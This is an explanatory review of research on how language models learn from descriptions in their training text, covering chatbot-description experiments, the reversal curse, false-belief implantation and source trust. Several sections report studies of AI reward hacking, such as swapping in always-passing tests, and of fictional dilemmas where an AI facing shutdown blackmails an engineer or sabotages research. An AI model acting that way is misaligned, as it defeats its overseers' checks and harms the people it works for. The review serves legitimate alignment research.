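That average is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can do one of the seven tasks by copying a sentence from the descriptions. Quokka's task was to answer every question with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". A perfect score on it would add about 14 points to the average.

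In another version of the experiment, Berglund and colleagues added training text about three more chatbots, with descriptions and 50 demonstrations of each, so that GPT-3 could learn that a chatbot's description predicts its answers. None of the demonstrations involved the seven test tasks. With this added text, the largest GPT-3 model averaged 37%, but its results varied widely between tasks.

| Chatbot | Described behaviour | Correct responses |
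|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Always gives the same sentence | 100% |
| Raccoon | Gives the opposite of an adjective | 70% |
| Aardvark | Gives a country's calling code | 60% |
| Narwhal | Says whether the input is positive or negative | 10% |
| Kakapo | Picks out the name in the input | 10% |
| Pangolin | Answers in German | 0% |
| Albatross | Answers incorrectly | 0% |

Raccoon and Aardvark provide the best evidence of learning from a description, because the right reply changes with each question and the model can't copy it from the training text. Pangolin's zero depends on the prompt format. With another format, GPT-3 replied in German even when the prompt named only the company Latent. To do this, it had to join two facts from separate documents, and German was almost the only task on which it could. The best average over all seven tasks in this harder test was 9%, from Meta's LLaMA-13B.

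Models could recall a description more easily than they could act on it. With enough training text, even the smallest GPT-3 model could report what a chatbot did. Acting on a description depended much more on model size, and average accuracy rose from 10% in the smallest GPT-3 model to 37% in the largest. In a separate test, models also learned which of two invented news sources to rely on, but this only required recalling the description.

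Some of that difference comes from ordinary ability, since small models also did worse when the description was in the prompt. But models of every size did better when the description was in the prompt than when it was only in their training. People can show a similar gap between knowing and responding. For example, the patient SP correctly expected a shock but did not sweat.

### Why would rewording help?

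Berglund and colleagues left this question open. One possibility is that a model soon learns to predict a repeated sentence word for word, after which further copies barely change its weights. The model can then continue that sentence but may have learned little it can use elsewhere. Predicting 300 different sentences about Pangolin is easier if the model learns what they have in common.

Word order may matter too. The researchers noticed that training a model on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" did not make it more likely to give his name after "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called". Some rewordings mention German before Pangolin, which would help with that problem. But word order can't fully explain why repetition failed for the chatbots, because the repeated sentence already put the name before the task, as the test required.

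Accuracy rose above that of an untrained model even when only a tenth of the descriptions were rewordings and the rest were repeats. Accuracy fell only modestly when ordinary web text made up 80% of the training text. Demonstrations of the three extra chatbots did not help unless the researchers also reworded the descriptions.

GPT-3 could already write German and produce antonyms before this experiment, because its pretraining data contained plenty of both, so the descriptions only had to teach it which name went with which ability. Similarly, the volunteers in the blue-square experiment already knew what a shock was. Berglund and colleagues suggest that a task with no examples in pretraining would be a harder test.

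### Telling a model about itself

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) replaced the invented chatbots with Claude. Developers often finish training a model with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a model might replace the test that checks its code with one that always passes.

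The researchers generated two sets of documents. One described a world in which Claude always tries to do what users want and never hacks its reward. The other described a world in which Claude cares about reward above all else and hacks it whenever it can. Both sets discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. The first set had 92.3 million tokens and the second had 149.9 million, and training made three passes through each set. The difference in size probably matters little, because most of the change in behaviour came within the first 59 million tokens of training.

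The largest model's rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the documents about a Claude that hacks, and fell to 3.5% after the documents about a Claude that never does. For a version of Claude Haiku, a smaller model, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first set and fell to 2.9% after the second. Terms related to reward hacking and machine learning were about equally common in both sets, so if exposure to the topic alone made a model more likely to hack, both sets should have raised the rate.

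The effect did not appear in every case. The second-largest model did not hack more after training on documents about a Claude that hacks, and Hu and colleagues could not explain why. The smallest did not hack less after training on the opposite documents, perhaps because it often failed to stay on task. The scoring was also loose. One test asked for a glowing phone review and counted excessive superlatives as a hack, so a model could be scored as hacking for doing what it was asked. This makes the absolute rates hard to interpret, though it affects the comparison between the two sets of documents less.

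The notes that the models wrote before answering also changed. In the largest model, the share of notes that reasoned about how to get reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3% after documents about a Claude that hacks, and from 0.5% to 2.2% after documents about a Claude that doesn't. The second increase probably occurred because some of those documents argued that serving users is the best way to earn reward, which still presents reward as a goal.

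Hu and colleagues then put the Haiku version through several kinds of training that developers use to turn a text predictor into an assistant. This removed nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviour, such as deception and tampering with tests. Smaller changes sometimes remained. Models trained on documents about a Claude that hacks still hacked slightly more, although some of these differences may be chance. The benefit of documents about a Claude that does not hack remained after reinforcement learning but not after training on example conversations. Developers normally use both kinds of training in turn, and Hu and colleagues expect that doing so would remove more of the effect.

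### Do descriptions work better than examples?

In Anthropic's May 2026 report *Teaching Claude Why*, which gives figures for both, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested Claude models on fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI reading a company's emails learns that it is about to be shut down and that the man responsible is having an affair. The AI could use the affair to blackmail him. In others, the AI has a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

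The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted a very similar temptation. The rate of misconduct, averaged over three dilemmas, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers got an equally low rate with only 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised users about their own dilemmas.

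All of these transcripts are examples, even those that show reasoning. To test the effect of descriptions, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents discussing Claude's constitution, together with fictional stories about AIs that act in line with it. The constitution does not directly mention these dilemmas, and the researchers did not write the stories to target them. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

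Comparing this large drop with the small one from 22% to 15% doesn't establish that descriptions work better, because one figure is for blackmail alone, the other is an average over three dilemmas, and the training procedures differed. The researchers' collection of documents also grew to over 300 million tokens, about ten times as much text as the transcripts. Its stories showed characters making good decisions, often with their thoughts. So the result shows that training on text quite unlike the test can change how a model behaves in the test, but it doesn't show that the descriptions alone caused the change. Kutasov and colleagues found that combining documents with examples worked best.

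Kutasov and colleagues also compared formats by rewriting documents as conversations in which a user asks about Claude's values and Claude answers with the same information. Models learned the facts better from the documents, but the documents were only slightly better on open-ended questions about how Claude would think or act. They suggest that models pick up most of their knowledge from documents in pretraining, whereas conversations mainly teach them how to use it. A model trained on the conversations might also learn that the assistant makes things up when someone asks about its values.

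A model can also learn a description of Claude without applying it to itself. Berglund and colleagues compare this to Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs daily medication. He won't look for the medicine until he suspects he is Brad Pitt. Kutasov and colleagues found some evidence of this. After training on the documents, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. In one of the dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved much worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

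In June 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported similar experiments with Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote a short list of good traits and generated blog posts, emails, research papers and discussion threads about a Gemini with those traits. They also generated conversations in which the assistant showed the traits. They tested the model under kinds of pressure that were not in the conversations. For example, it played a therapist whose client tried to get it to endorse a delusion.

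Training on the conversations improved behaviour on all four tests, though sometimes only mildly. Training on the documents improved it on most of the tests, and the two gains often added together. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which values matter most, models trained on the documents named the listed traits much more often than models trained on conversations alone. But the early versions could name the traits before they reliably showed them in conversation, the same gap that Berglund and colleagues found in GPT-3.

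Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that models that knew more about the constitution also blackmailed less. The two findings can both be true, because more training text could improve knowledge first and conduct later.

The researchers at Google DeepMind got no benefit from the documents for weeks, and the documents often damaged the model's general abilities. They suspect that the content was part of the problem. In many early documents, a character criticised something Gemini had done and then suddenly realised that Gemini had been right. These documents were meant to show that Gemini had acted well, but they also contained a lot of criticism.

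*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison so far. It uses an invented world in which AI clerks assign ships' crews to trading voyages. A clerk can choose the cheapest crew or follow the Charter, a set of rules that give priority to, for instance, the crew with the fewest voyages that year. The researchers trained models on documents about clerks who follow the Charter, then on 8,192 example decisions in which the Charter's choice was also the cheapest. The examples therefore taught the job without showing which policy was behind the choices. Finally, the researchers tested the models on cases where the two policies would choose different crews.

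Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion weights, chose the Charter's crew 22% of the time after reading only unrelated text. It did so 65% of the time after reading the usual documents, about half of which contained worked examples, but only 37% of the time when Baines and colleagues replaced those examples with the same amount of description. So about two-thirds of the gain depended on the examples.

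The remaining 15 points are probably a real effect of description, but the researchers trained only one model per condition, and models trained on different amounts of unrelated text ranged from 18% to 29%. The descriptive documents also contained examples. One that Baines and colleagues reproduce compares two named crews and explains which should go first.

### Descriptions that take effect later

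A description sometimes has no visible effect until further training or a prompt reveals it. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) invented three characters with two traits each. Ducky, for example, explains science in the style of a playful rubber duck and discourages people from keeping their friends. For each character, they trained two fairly small models on 1,000 documents, such as encyclopedia-style articles and stories, mixed with ordinary web text.

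After this training, neither model discouraged friendship in any of 100 sampled answers. This is not surprising, because the documents were about Ducky and nothing in the questions suggested that the model was Ducky. The researchers then trained the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the rubber-duck style. After that, the models also urged users to let their friendships drift away. Across the three characters and both models, the trait missing from the examples appeared in 23% to 93% of answers. It never appeared in models trained on the same examples without the documents.

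To test whether any further training would bring out the hidden trait, Hahm and colleagues also trained one of the models on similar but different behaviour, such as explaining science in another style. The trait then appeared in at most 10% of answers. Even without further training, the model discouraged friendship in 45% of its answers when the prompt told it to explain things like a rubber duck.

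These rates are far above the 17% that Berglund and colleagues obtained from rewording alone, but the tests differ. Once a model talks like a rubber duck, it has a strong cue to the rest of Ducky's character, whereas GPT-3's only cue was a name. The stories may also have shown Ducky in action, so the documents probably contained examples as well as descriptions.

Hahm and colleagues then added documents about a second character, who discourages friendship and recommends whisky. No document mentioned whisky together with the rubber-duck style, yet after training on the style alone, the model recommended whisky 64% of the time. The equivalent figures for the other two characters were 71% and 100%.

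This resembles the test in which GPT-3 had to join two facts, except that here the conclusion doesn't follow. If Pangolin answers in German and Latent released Pangolin, then Latent's assistant answers in German. But one character who discourages friendship may like whisky without Ducky liking it too. The model seems to have linked Ducky to whisky because both were associated with discouraging friendship, which is how a chain of associations would work.

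A description can also affect what a model learns from rewards. Berglund and colleagues asked LLaMA-7B in English to write film reviews as Pangolin, and gave it up to one point for a positive tone and ten points for replying in German. A model trained on descriptions of Pangolin was soon replying in German 88% of the time. An otherwise similar model trained without them never found the larger reward. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that a model sometimes produces, so the description probably made German replies just common enough to be reinforced.

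Hu and colleagues saw something similar. They took models whose later training had left them with very little reasoning about reward, and trained them further on tasks that rewarded hacking. All of the models learned to hack, but those that had earlier been trained on documents about a reward-hacking Claude reasoned about reward substantially more often than the others. So a developer who tests a model right after training it on documents may miss part of the documents' effect.

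### What makes the effect larger or smaller?

Baines and colleagues varied model size and the amount of text each model read. The table shows how often models chose the Charter's crew when a cheaper one was available. The text included worked examples, so the figures show the effect of the documents as a whole, not of description alone.

| Model | Text read (millions of tokens) | Charter documents | Unrelated text |
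|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 50 | 12% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1 | 18% | 21% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5 | 39% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 19 | 49% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50 | 65% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50 | 62% | 26% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion weights) | 190 | 90% | 37% |

Training on more text hardly changed the smallest model. For the 12-billion-weight model, a million tokens had no effect, but 50 million tripled the rate. A model with more than twice as many weights gained no more from the same amount of text. The largest model did no better with a billion tokens than with 190 million, although at about 90% it had little room to improve. So a model seems to need a certain size and a certain amount of text, beyond which the gains from more of either are less certain. The GPT-3 results improved more steadily with size, perhaps because all those models were still bad at the task.

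Later examples can easily outweigh the documents. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases in which the clerk violated the Charter by choosing the cheapest crew. The largest model then followed the Charter 13% of the time, down from 90%. The documents still had a little influence, since a model trained on unrelated text and then the same examples followed the Charter only 5% of the time. In conversation, the answers from the model trained on the documents still showed knowledge of the Charter's rules and stated a preference for following rules over making a profit.

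The researchers also gave 164 informative examples of following the Charter to a model that had never read about it. Its rate of doing so rose from 37% to 77%, about three-quarters of the effect of 190 million tokens of documents. For the ideal learner of Nguyen and colleagues, one precise description was worth about 106 demonstrations. Real models learn far less than that from a description, at least when they read it in training.

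The documents' effect also depends on the kind of training that follows. When Baines and colleagues replaced the example decisions with reinforcement learning on the same task, the documents made a difference of only eight points, compared with 34 after training on examples. Some of these models reasoned in writing before they chose. The model trained on documents about the Charter often discussed its rules, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in those documents, but still chose the cheapest crew.

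Kutasov and colleagues, however, found that the benefits of their documents survived reinforcement learning. Their later training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. In the experiment with the crews, the rewards favoured neither the Charter nor the cheapest choice.

Finally, the effect tends to shrink as the test becomes less like the documents. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on text that included about 1% synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AI behaved well in some documents and deceived people or sought power in others. The researchers then asked the models multiple-choice questions about what an AI assistant would do. For most of the questions, they had generated thousands of documents about similar situations.

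On those questions, a model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option 45% of the time. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs reduced this to 9%, while adding documents about badly behaved ones raised it to 51%. On questions with no matching documents, the documents about well-behaved AIs still reduced the rate from 40% to 6%, but those about badly behaved AIs had no effect. The benefit also lasted through later training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, models that had read about well-behaved AIs chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for models trained on ordinary text. Since the documents described AIs making the same kind of choice that appeared in the test, they were closer to examples than the documents Hu and colleagues used.

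In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a more capable model, about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. One copy was trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs, another on the same amount about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then had reasoning training on mathematics and code, with no safety training. On the multiple-choice questions, they ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than those Tice and colleagues had found. In more realistic conversations, the copies trained on the two opposite sets behaved about equally well. When the models worked as agents, for instance on coding problems that they could pass only by cheating, the documents made no overall difference.

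Another distant test is whether models follow rules that nobody has demonstrated. Baines and colleagues gave models examples of five of the Charter's rules and taught two others only through documents. The largest model followed those two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had read unrelated text. The gain was smaller when the documents described the two rules without illustrating them. The researchers also invented Python 4, a programming language with rules such as ending every line with two semicolons. After reading about it, models practised four of its eight special rules. After this practice, they followed the other four less often than before. Unlike German, these rules were new to the models, so this test comes closer to the harder one that Berglund and colleagues had proposed.

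In conversation, both OpenAI models trained on documents about AI conduct behaved at least as well as the model trained without such documents. On one test, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did best. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made good and bad conduct more salient, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. If so, the models were responding to the subject of the documents rather than to the claims in them.

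## Do models learn what a description says, or which words go together?

GPT-3 may have replied in German as Pangolin only because it was trained on hundreds of sentences that mentioned Pangolin and German together. If so, sentences stating that Pangolin hates German or refuses to speak it should have had much the same effect.

The explanation is especially plausible for chatbots whose task has a short name. Aardvark gives a country's calling code, so a model might reply to "Australia" with "The calling code for Australia is +61". To begin that sentence, it needs only a link from "Aardvark" to "calling code", and its general knowledge can supply the rest. A researcher who reran the experiment in 2023 raised this problem and counted only bare answers such as "+61". Accuracy fell from 34% to 17%, but recovered when the prompt included a few examples of short answers. So the model could often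 answer without first naming the task, though it could still have used the same link.

A model could link particular words, or it could link ideas, so that it would associate Pangolin with German in any wording. Most experiments designed to rule out simple matching have tested only links between words.

### Descriptions against demonstrations

In *Tell, Don't Show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) trained Llama-2 7B Chat, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, on descriptions that conflicted with the pattern in its demonstrations. In the demonstrations, a user asked how to deal with a problem such as an infected ear or a broken chair. The assistant refused every question about a body part, starting with "Sorry", and answered every question about an object, starting with "Sure".

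The researchers covered four body parts and four objects only in descriptions, not in demonstrations. The descriptions told the model to give advice about half of them and to refuse to advise on the other half, with 200 wordings of each instruction. For example, the model might see the assistant refuse every medical question but read that it should answer questions about hips.

Models trained on the demonstrations alone usually gave "Sure" a probability of about 1% when the question concerned a body part. To measure what the descriptions added, Meinke and Evans calculated the change in the log-odds of the two replies:

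Shift = s × [log(p₂(Sure) / p₂(Sorry)) − log(p₁(Sure) / p₁(Sorry))]

Here p₁ is a probability from the model trained only on demonstrations, and p₂ is the same probability from the model trained on the descriptions as well. The sign s is +1 if the descriptions recommended giving advice and −1 if they recommended refusing, so a positive shift always means the model moved in the recommended direction. The logarithms are natural, so the shift is measured in nats.

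Over 20 training runs, the average shift was 0.58 nats, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.94. The descriptions had a real but small effect. The average shift multiplies the odds by e^0.58, or about 1.79, so if "Sure" starts with a probability of 1%, it rises to about 1.8%.

Meinke and Evans say the change is equivalent to a rise from 1% to 3%, but that would take a shift of about 1.1 nats. Even the top of their confidence interval would raise the probability to only about 2.5%, so the model would still refuse nearly every time.

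### Can keyword matching explain the effect?

In a second experiment, the models wrote short profiles of teachers from different countries. In one version, about 80% of the European teachers in the training profiles were men and about 80% of the African teachers were women. The researchers left some countries out of the profiles and described their teachers instead, stating for instance that nearly all teachers in Italy were women. A model would make about 20% of Italian teachers women if it followed the European pattern, and about 90% if it followed the description.

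The average shift was 0.52 nats for the largest GPT-3 model and 1.46 for Llama-2 7B. These shifts would raise the share of women from 20% to about 30% and 52%, respectively. Descriptions can therefore matter quite a lot when the demonstrations leave some uncertainty. Model size made less difference than one might expect. The smallest GPT-3 model has less than 1/400 as many weights as the largest, but it still shifted by 0.31 nats.

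Word matching could produce such a shift if "female" often appeared near "Italy" in the descriptions. Meinke and Evans reduced this problem by using "not male" in roughly as many descriptions as "female". They also changed the test so that its important words no longer matched those in the descriptions. The table gives the shift in nats for each version.

| Version of the test | GPT-3 (175 billion weights) | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B |
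|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 1.46 | 0.99 |
| The prompt names the capital city instead of the country | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| The descriptions name large cities instead of the country | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| The descriptions use "men" and "women" instead of "male" and "female" | 0.35 | 1.06 | 0.37 |

Every shift was in the right direction, and nearly all shifts in the full set of tests were statistically significant. In another test, the profile began with the teacher's name, so the model generated a man's or a woman's name before the gender. Llama-2 7B still shifted by 0.87 nats.

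The smaller shifts suggest that matching words accounts for part of the original effect, but it may not explain the whole reduction. A fact about a country's teachers may not hold in its capital, so a cautious reader would also be less sure about a teacher from Rome.

Meinke and Evans conclude that the models show rudimentary reasoning. Their results clearly count against a link between particular words, but a link between ideas could still explain them. A model could associate Rome with Italy and Italy with women, so that a mention of Rome makes a woman's name more likely.

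Larger sets of documents can produce effects even further from the original wording. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used synthetic document finetuning to teach Llama 3.3 70B, a larger Meta model, false claims, for example that cakes are usually baked at 450°F. They then gave it tasks that the claims would affect only indirectly, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long its ovens last. The model's answers were often consistent with the false claims. Although all the documents were in English, the model accepted the claims about as often when asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean as when asked in English.

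No simple link between English words would do this. However, the documents discussed some implications of each claim, so the model did not have to infer every consequence.

### Linking facts that have nothing to do with each other

If models learn which ideas go together, they should also connect facts that have no sensible relation. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this on five models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They divided invented people into five groups. In one version, each group lived in a different city and spoke that city's language. In another, the members of each group lived in the same country and wrote code in the same programming language.

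The models learned the first fact about everyone but the second fact about only a fifth of the people. For example, a model might learn that several people live in France and code in Java, and then that Raul lives in France. The researchers measured how highly the model ranked Java among all possible answers for Raul's programming language.

For cities and languages, the models almost always ranked the correct answer first. They also learned to connect countries with programming languages, professions with colours, and sports with music, though less reliably. A further version paired cities with the wrong languages. In 17 of the 20 combinations of these four versions and five models, the average rank was better than random guessing among the five answers of the right kind would give, though sometimes only slightly.

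Huang and colleagues call the unfounded connections hallucinations and argue that they come from the same process as the sensible ones. The word is a little harsh, because everyone from France whose programming language the model had learned coded in Java. A person might make the same guess but, if asked, would probably also notice that living in France is no reason to use Java. The models evidently formed the connection without such a reason, as in the earlier experiment in which a character's taste for whisky spread to Ducky.

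### What if the text is marked as false?

A warning that a claim is false reverses what a reader should conclude without changing which ideas appear together. Slocum and colleagues added such warnings to their training documents. One version began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. Another also summarised the false account and identified the untrue parts.

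The warnings weakened belief only in obviously false claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They had little or no effect on more plausible false claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. Drawing more attention to the warning did not help, even when the warning described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

The model could understand these warnings, since it easily recognised that the documents were false when the researchers showed them to it and asked whether they were trustworthy. During training, it either did not use this ability or used it and absorbed the claims anyway. People can also lose track of a denial, as Gilbert's readers did when a second task distracted them, but the model had no comparable distraction.

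The training objective may explain the difference, because learning the false claims helps the model predict the document whether or not a warning comes first. The warning soon becomes easy to predict. Ideally, the model would learn to make the claims only after a warning, but nothing in training penalises it for making them elsewhere.

One change did prevent the false beliefs. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on conversations instead of documents, and began each conversation by telling the model that the following account was false but that it must pretend the account was true. When the trained model was used without that instruction, it did not repeat the claims. They suggest that the training affected the model's role-play but not its usual answers.

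A simpler reason may be that the instruction contained the false account, so the model could have taken its answers from the prompt without storing them. But the longer warning on the documents also summarised the false account, and the model still came to believe the plausible claims. Telling the model to pretend worked less well in documents than in conversations, so the format evidently matters too.

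The position of the denial could matter too, since a notice at the top of a document is easier to separate from the claim than a "not" in the same statement. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues briefly tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), using Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights. They taught the model invented aliases for famous people and marked each statement with "is" or "is not".

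When asked directly who an alias stood for, the model gave the named person more often after "is" than after "is not". When asked about the person's life, such as which country they had lived in, the wording made no such difference. The model had therefore taken some account of "not", but only on the more direct questions, perhaps because neither wording had taught it enough to answer the others.

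Models also make mistakes with denials in a prompt. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), researchers at Seoul National University asked models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Depending on the model, 37% to 71% of the answers were the same as without the "not" (Madrid, in this example). So a model's failure to learn from a denial does not always come from training. Slocum and colleagues' model is a clearer case of a failure that does, because it recognised the warnings when they were in its prompt.

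Some negative descriptions do work, such as the documents about a Claude that never hacks its reward. This may be because they also described what Claude does instead, whereas a warning that a document is false doesn't give the model anything to replace the claim with.

### Learning A to B but not B to A

A person who learns that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* can usually say both who composed it and what Hawthorne composed. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that language models often learn to answer only one of these questions. They trained GPT-3 on invented facts, each reworded 30 ways with the name and description in the same order. The name came first for some facts, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and second for others.

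| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

When the facts put the name before the description, the model given the description was no more likely to produce the right name than a random name. Larger models, more facts and examples of other facts in both orders did not help. But models could easily reverse a statement in their prompt.

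The same thing happened with instructions about behaviour. The researchers trained models from Meta's first Llama family on instructions to give particular answers to particular questions, such as *Charlotte's Web* when someone asks about a favourite childhood book. They also included examples for most of the questions and tested the models on the rest. When the question came before the answer in the instructions, every model answered more than 80% of the test questions correctly. When the answer came first, accuracy was below 7%, which was probably chance.

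The order therefore determined whether a description changed behaviour at all. Both wordings call for the same behaviour, so this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model had stored a proposition it could use freely. The model seems instead to have learned a one-way link. People show a weaker asymmetry when they think of pepper after salt more easily than salt after pepper, but they can make the association in both directions, whereas the models showed no sign of learning the reverse.

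Word order also makes the experiment on teachers harder to interpret. One description that Meinke and Evans reproduce says there are "scarcely any male teachers" in a country, and names the country last. If models learn mainly from earlier words to later ones, this sentence would do little to link the country to men. Another example names the country first and "women" later, which should link the two strongly. So balancing "female" against "not male" may not have cancelled out the effect of word matching.

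### Is the reversal curse still a problem?

The gap is much smaller in recent models when they answer questions about real facts. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. When given one of those parents, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son.

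*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Among facts that GPT-5 could reproduce in their original context, it correctly answered 82.9% of questions in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When it could reason before answering, the gap shrank from nine points to two. These results are not directly comparable with the celebrity test. A fact on Wikipedia probably also appears elsewhere in the opposite order, but few people write about a celebrity's mother without mentioning the celebrity first.

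In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues infer that models learn the connection in both directions but have trouble recalling one of them. The result doesn't show that the reverse connection exists, because a one-way link could also explain it. If a model is asked which band first played at the Boardwalk club and is given four names, it could start from each name and check where that band first played. Reasoning before answering could help in the same way, by letting the model think of candidates and check them.

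Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, offer better evidence that models understand more than the reversal curse suggests. They trained small models from scratch on text about invented families. For most families, the text stated each relationship both ways, such as "A is B's father" and "B is A's son." For the test families, it stated only one of the two.

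In the best conditions, models that had read only "A is the father of B" could answer "Who is the son of A?" more than 95% of the time. They had never read that B is A's son, so they must have learned how "father" and "son" are related. But this question names A and asks for B, which is the same order as in the original sentence. Accuracy dropped sharply when the question named B and asked for A.

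An association from A to B alone would not support the change from "father" to "son", so these models learned something about the relation but could use it in only one direction. Zhu and colleagues attribute this problem to predicting text from left to right. Diffusion models, which generate text differently, did not have it.

Changing the training can also help. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that standard training still produced almost no correct answers to reverse questions. When they hid parts of each fact and trained Gemma 3 4B to fill them in, it correctly answered 45% of reverse questions about invented celebrities. The improvement disappeared if the training never hid the name at the start of the fact. The model had to practise going from the end of a fact to its beginning, and even then they found little sign that it stored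 both directions as a single fact.

### Can a model learn which source to trust?

A sensible reader gives more weight to a source that has been right before. In the chatbot study, Berglund and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 does the same, using two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, that gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included a description with no source, which matched one of the two. They then asked GPT-3 what the other 20 did.

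| How often TechNews was right | How often GPT-3 agreed with TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

GPT-3 nearly always chose the more reliable source, even when that source had been wrong a quarter of the time. This is sensible if it can give only one answer. But the test required GPT-3 to state what each chatbot did, not to behave like the chatbot. Early results from combining this test with the one that required the behaviour were inconclusive.

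Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether a source's track record also affects how much a model later learns from it. They marked each statement about an alias with one of two random six-character strings, so that the model could not rely on prior knowledge of the sources. Statements with one marker agreed with the training questions and answers about that alias, while statements with the other contradicted them. After the model had learned this pattern, they trained it on statements about new aliases, with the same markers but no questions or answers.

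The model learned more from the new statements that carried the reliable marker. The difference was small but consistent over 20 training runs. When statements with the reliable marker were true 95% of the time, the model learned more from the false ones than from true statements with the usually unreliable marker. It was therefore responding to the marker's record and not just to how well each statement fit the other evidence.

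The model still absorbed some of what the unreliable source stated. In the first stage, this made its answers slightly worse than if it had read no statement about those aliases. The researchers think this probably happened because the alias and the name appeared close together. In a test that asked for the person's name, the model learned more from a new marker than from the reliable one. The researchers could not explain this result, though the model may have mainly learned to discount the unreliable source.

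These findings seem to conflict with the failure of explicit warnings. The likely difference is that a source's record helped the model predict other text during training. If TechNews stated that a chatbot answers in French, a later sentence without a source was likely to repeat it, so the model could use the source to improve its predictions. Slocum and colleagues' warnings did not help the model predict anything outside the documents. If this is right, a model learns to trust a source when that source's claims tend to reappear elsewhere, so it could also learn to trust a source that repeats popular falsehoods.

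### How much of a description does a model keep?

Models retain the content of a description best. A model can use that content when the wording or language changes, and in tasks that depend on it only indirectly, so it learns more than which words go together. It can also learn how two things are related, at least when it has seen that relation in many other cases.

A model keeps the rest less reliably. It can often use what it learns only in the order the text presented it, and labelling the text as false may have no effect on whether the model treats it as true. The model takes the source into account if earlier training has made the source useful for prediction.

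This is more than an association between words, because association alone would not let a model work out that A's father is someone whose son is A. But a person who understood a proposition would normally be able to use it in both directions, and would stop believing it once they learned it was false. Models can often do both when the same text is in their prompt, so the problem is not simply that they can't understand it.

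A developer who wants to train a model on descriptions should mention the situation before the behaviour, and describe what the model does, not just what it avoids. Leaving out a false or unwanted description is safer than including it with a warning.

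## What changes inside a model trained on a description?

Suppose a developer finetunes a model on the statement that John Doe lives in Tokyo, and the model can then answer that people in his city speak Japanese. On a training-time account, the model made this inference during finetuning, so its weights now link John Doe directly to Japanese. On a prompt-time account, the model stored only that he lives in Tokyo, and it infers the language when someone asks.

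The model gives the same answer either way, but the two accounts differ about what it has stored. If it draws the conclusion when prompted, it has kept the original fact in a form it can combine with other knowledge, whereas if it drew the conclusion in training, it may have kept only new tendencies, such as producing "Japanese" after a mention of John Doe.

Researchers can tell the accounts apart by looking for the step from Tokyo to Japanese inside the network. If the model takes that step when prompted, changing the part responsible should change the answer, and the model should also be able to combine two new facts it learned separately. If the conclusion is already in the weights, changing the model's information about Tokyo should not change the answer.

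### Looking up one fact and then another

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, called its activations, which hold what the network has computed so far. Within a single prediction step, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones.

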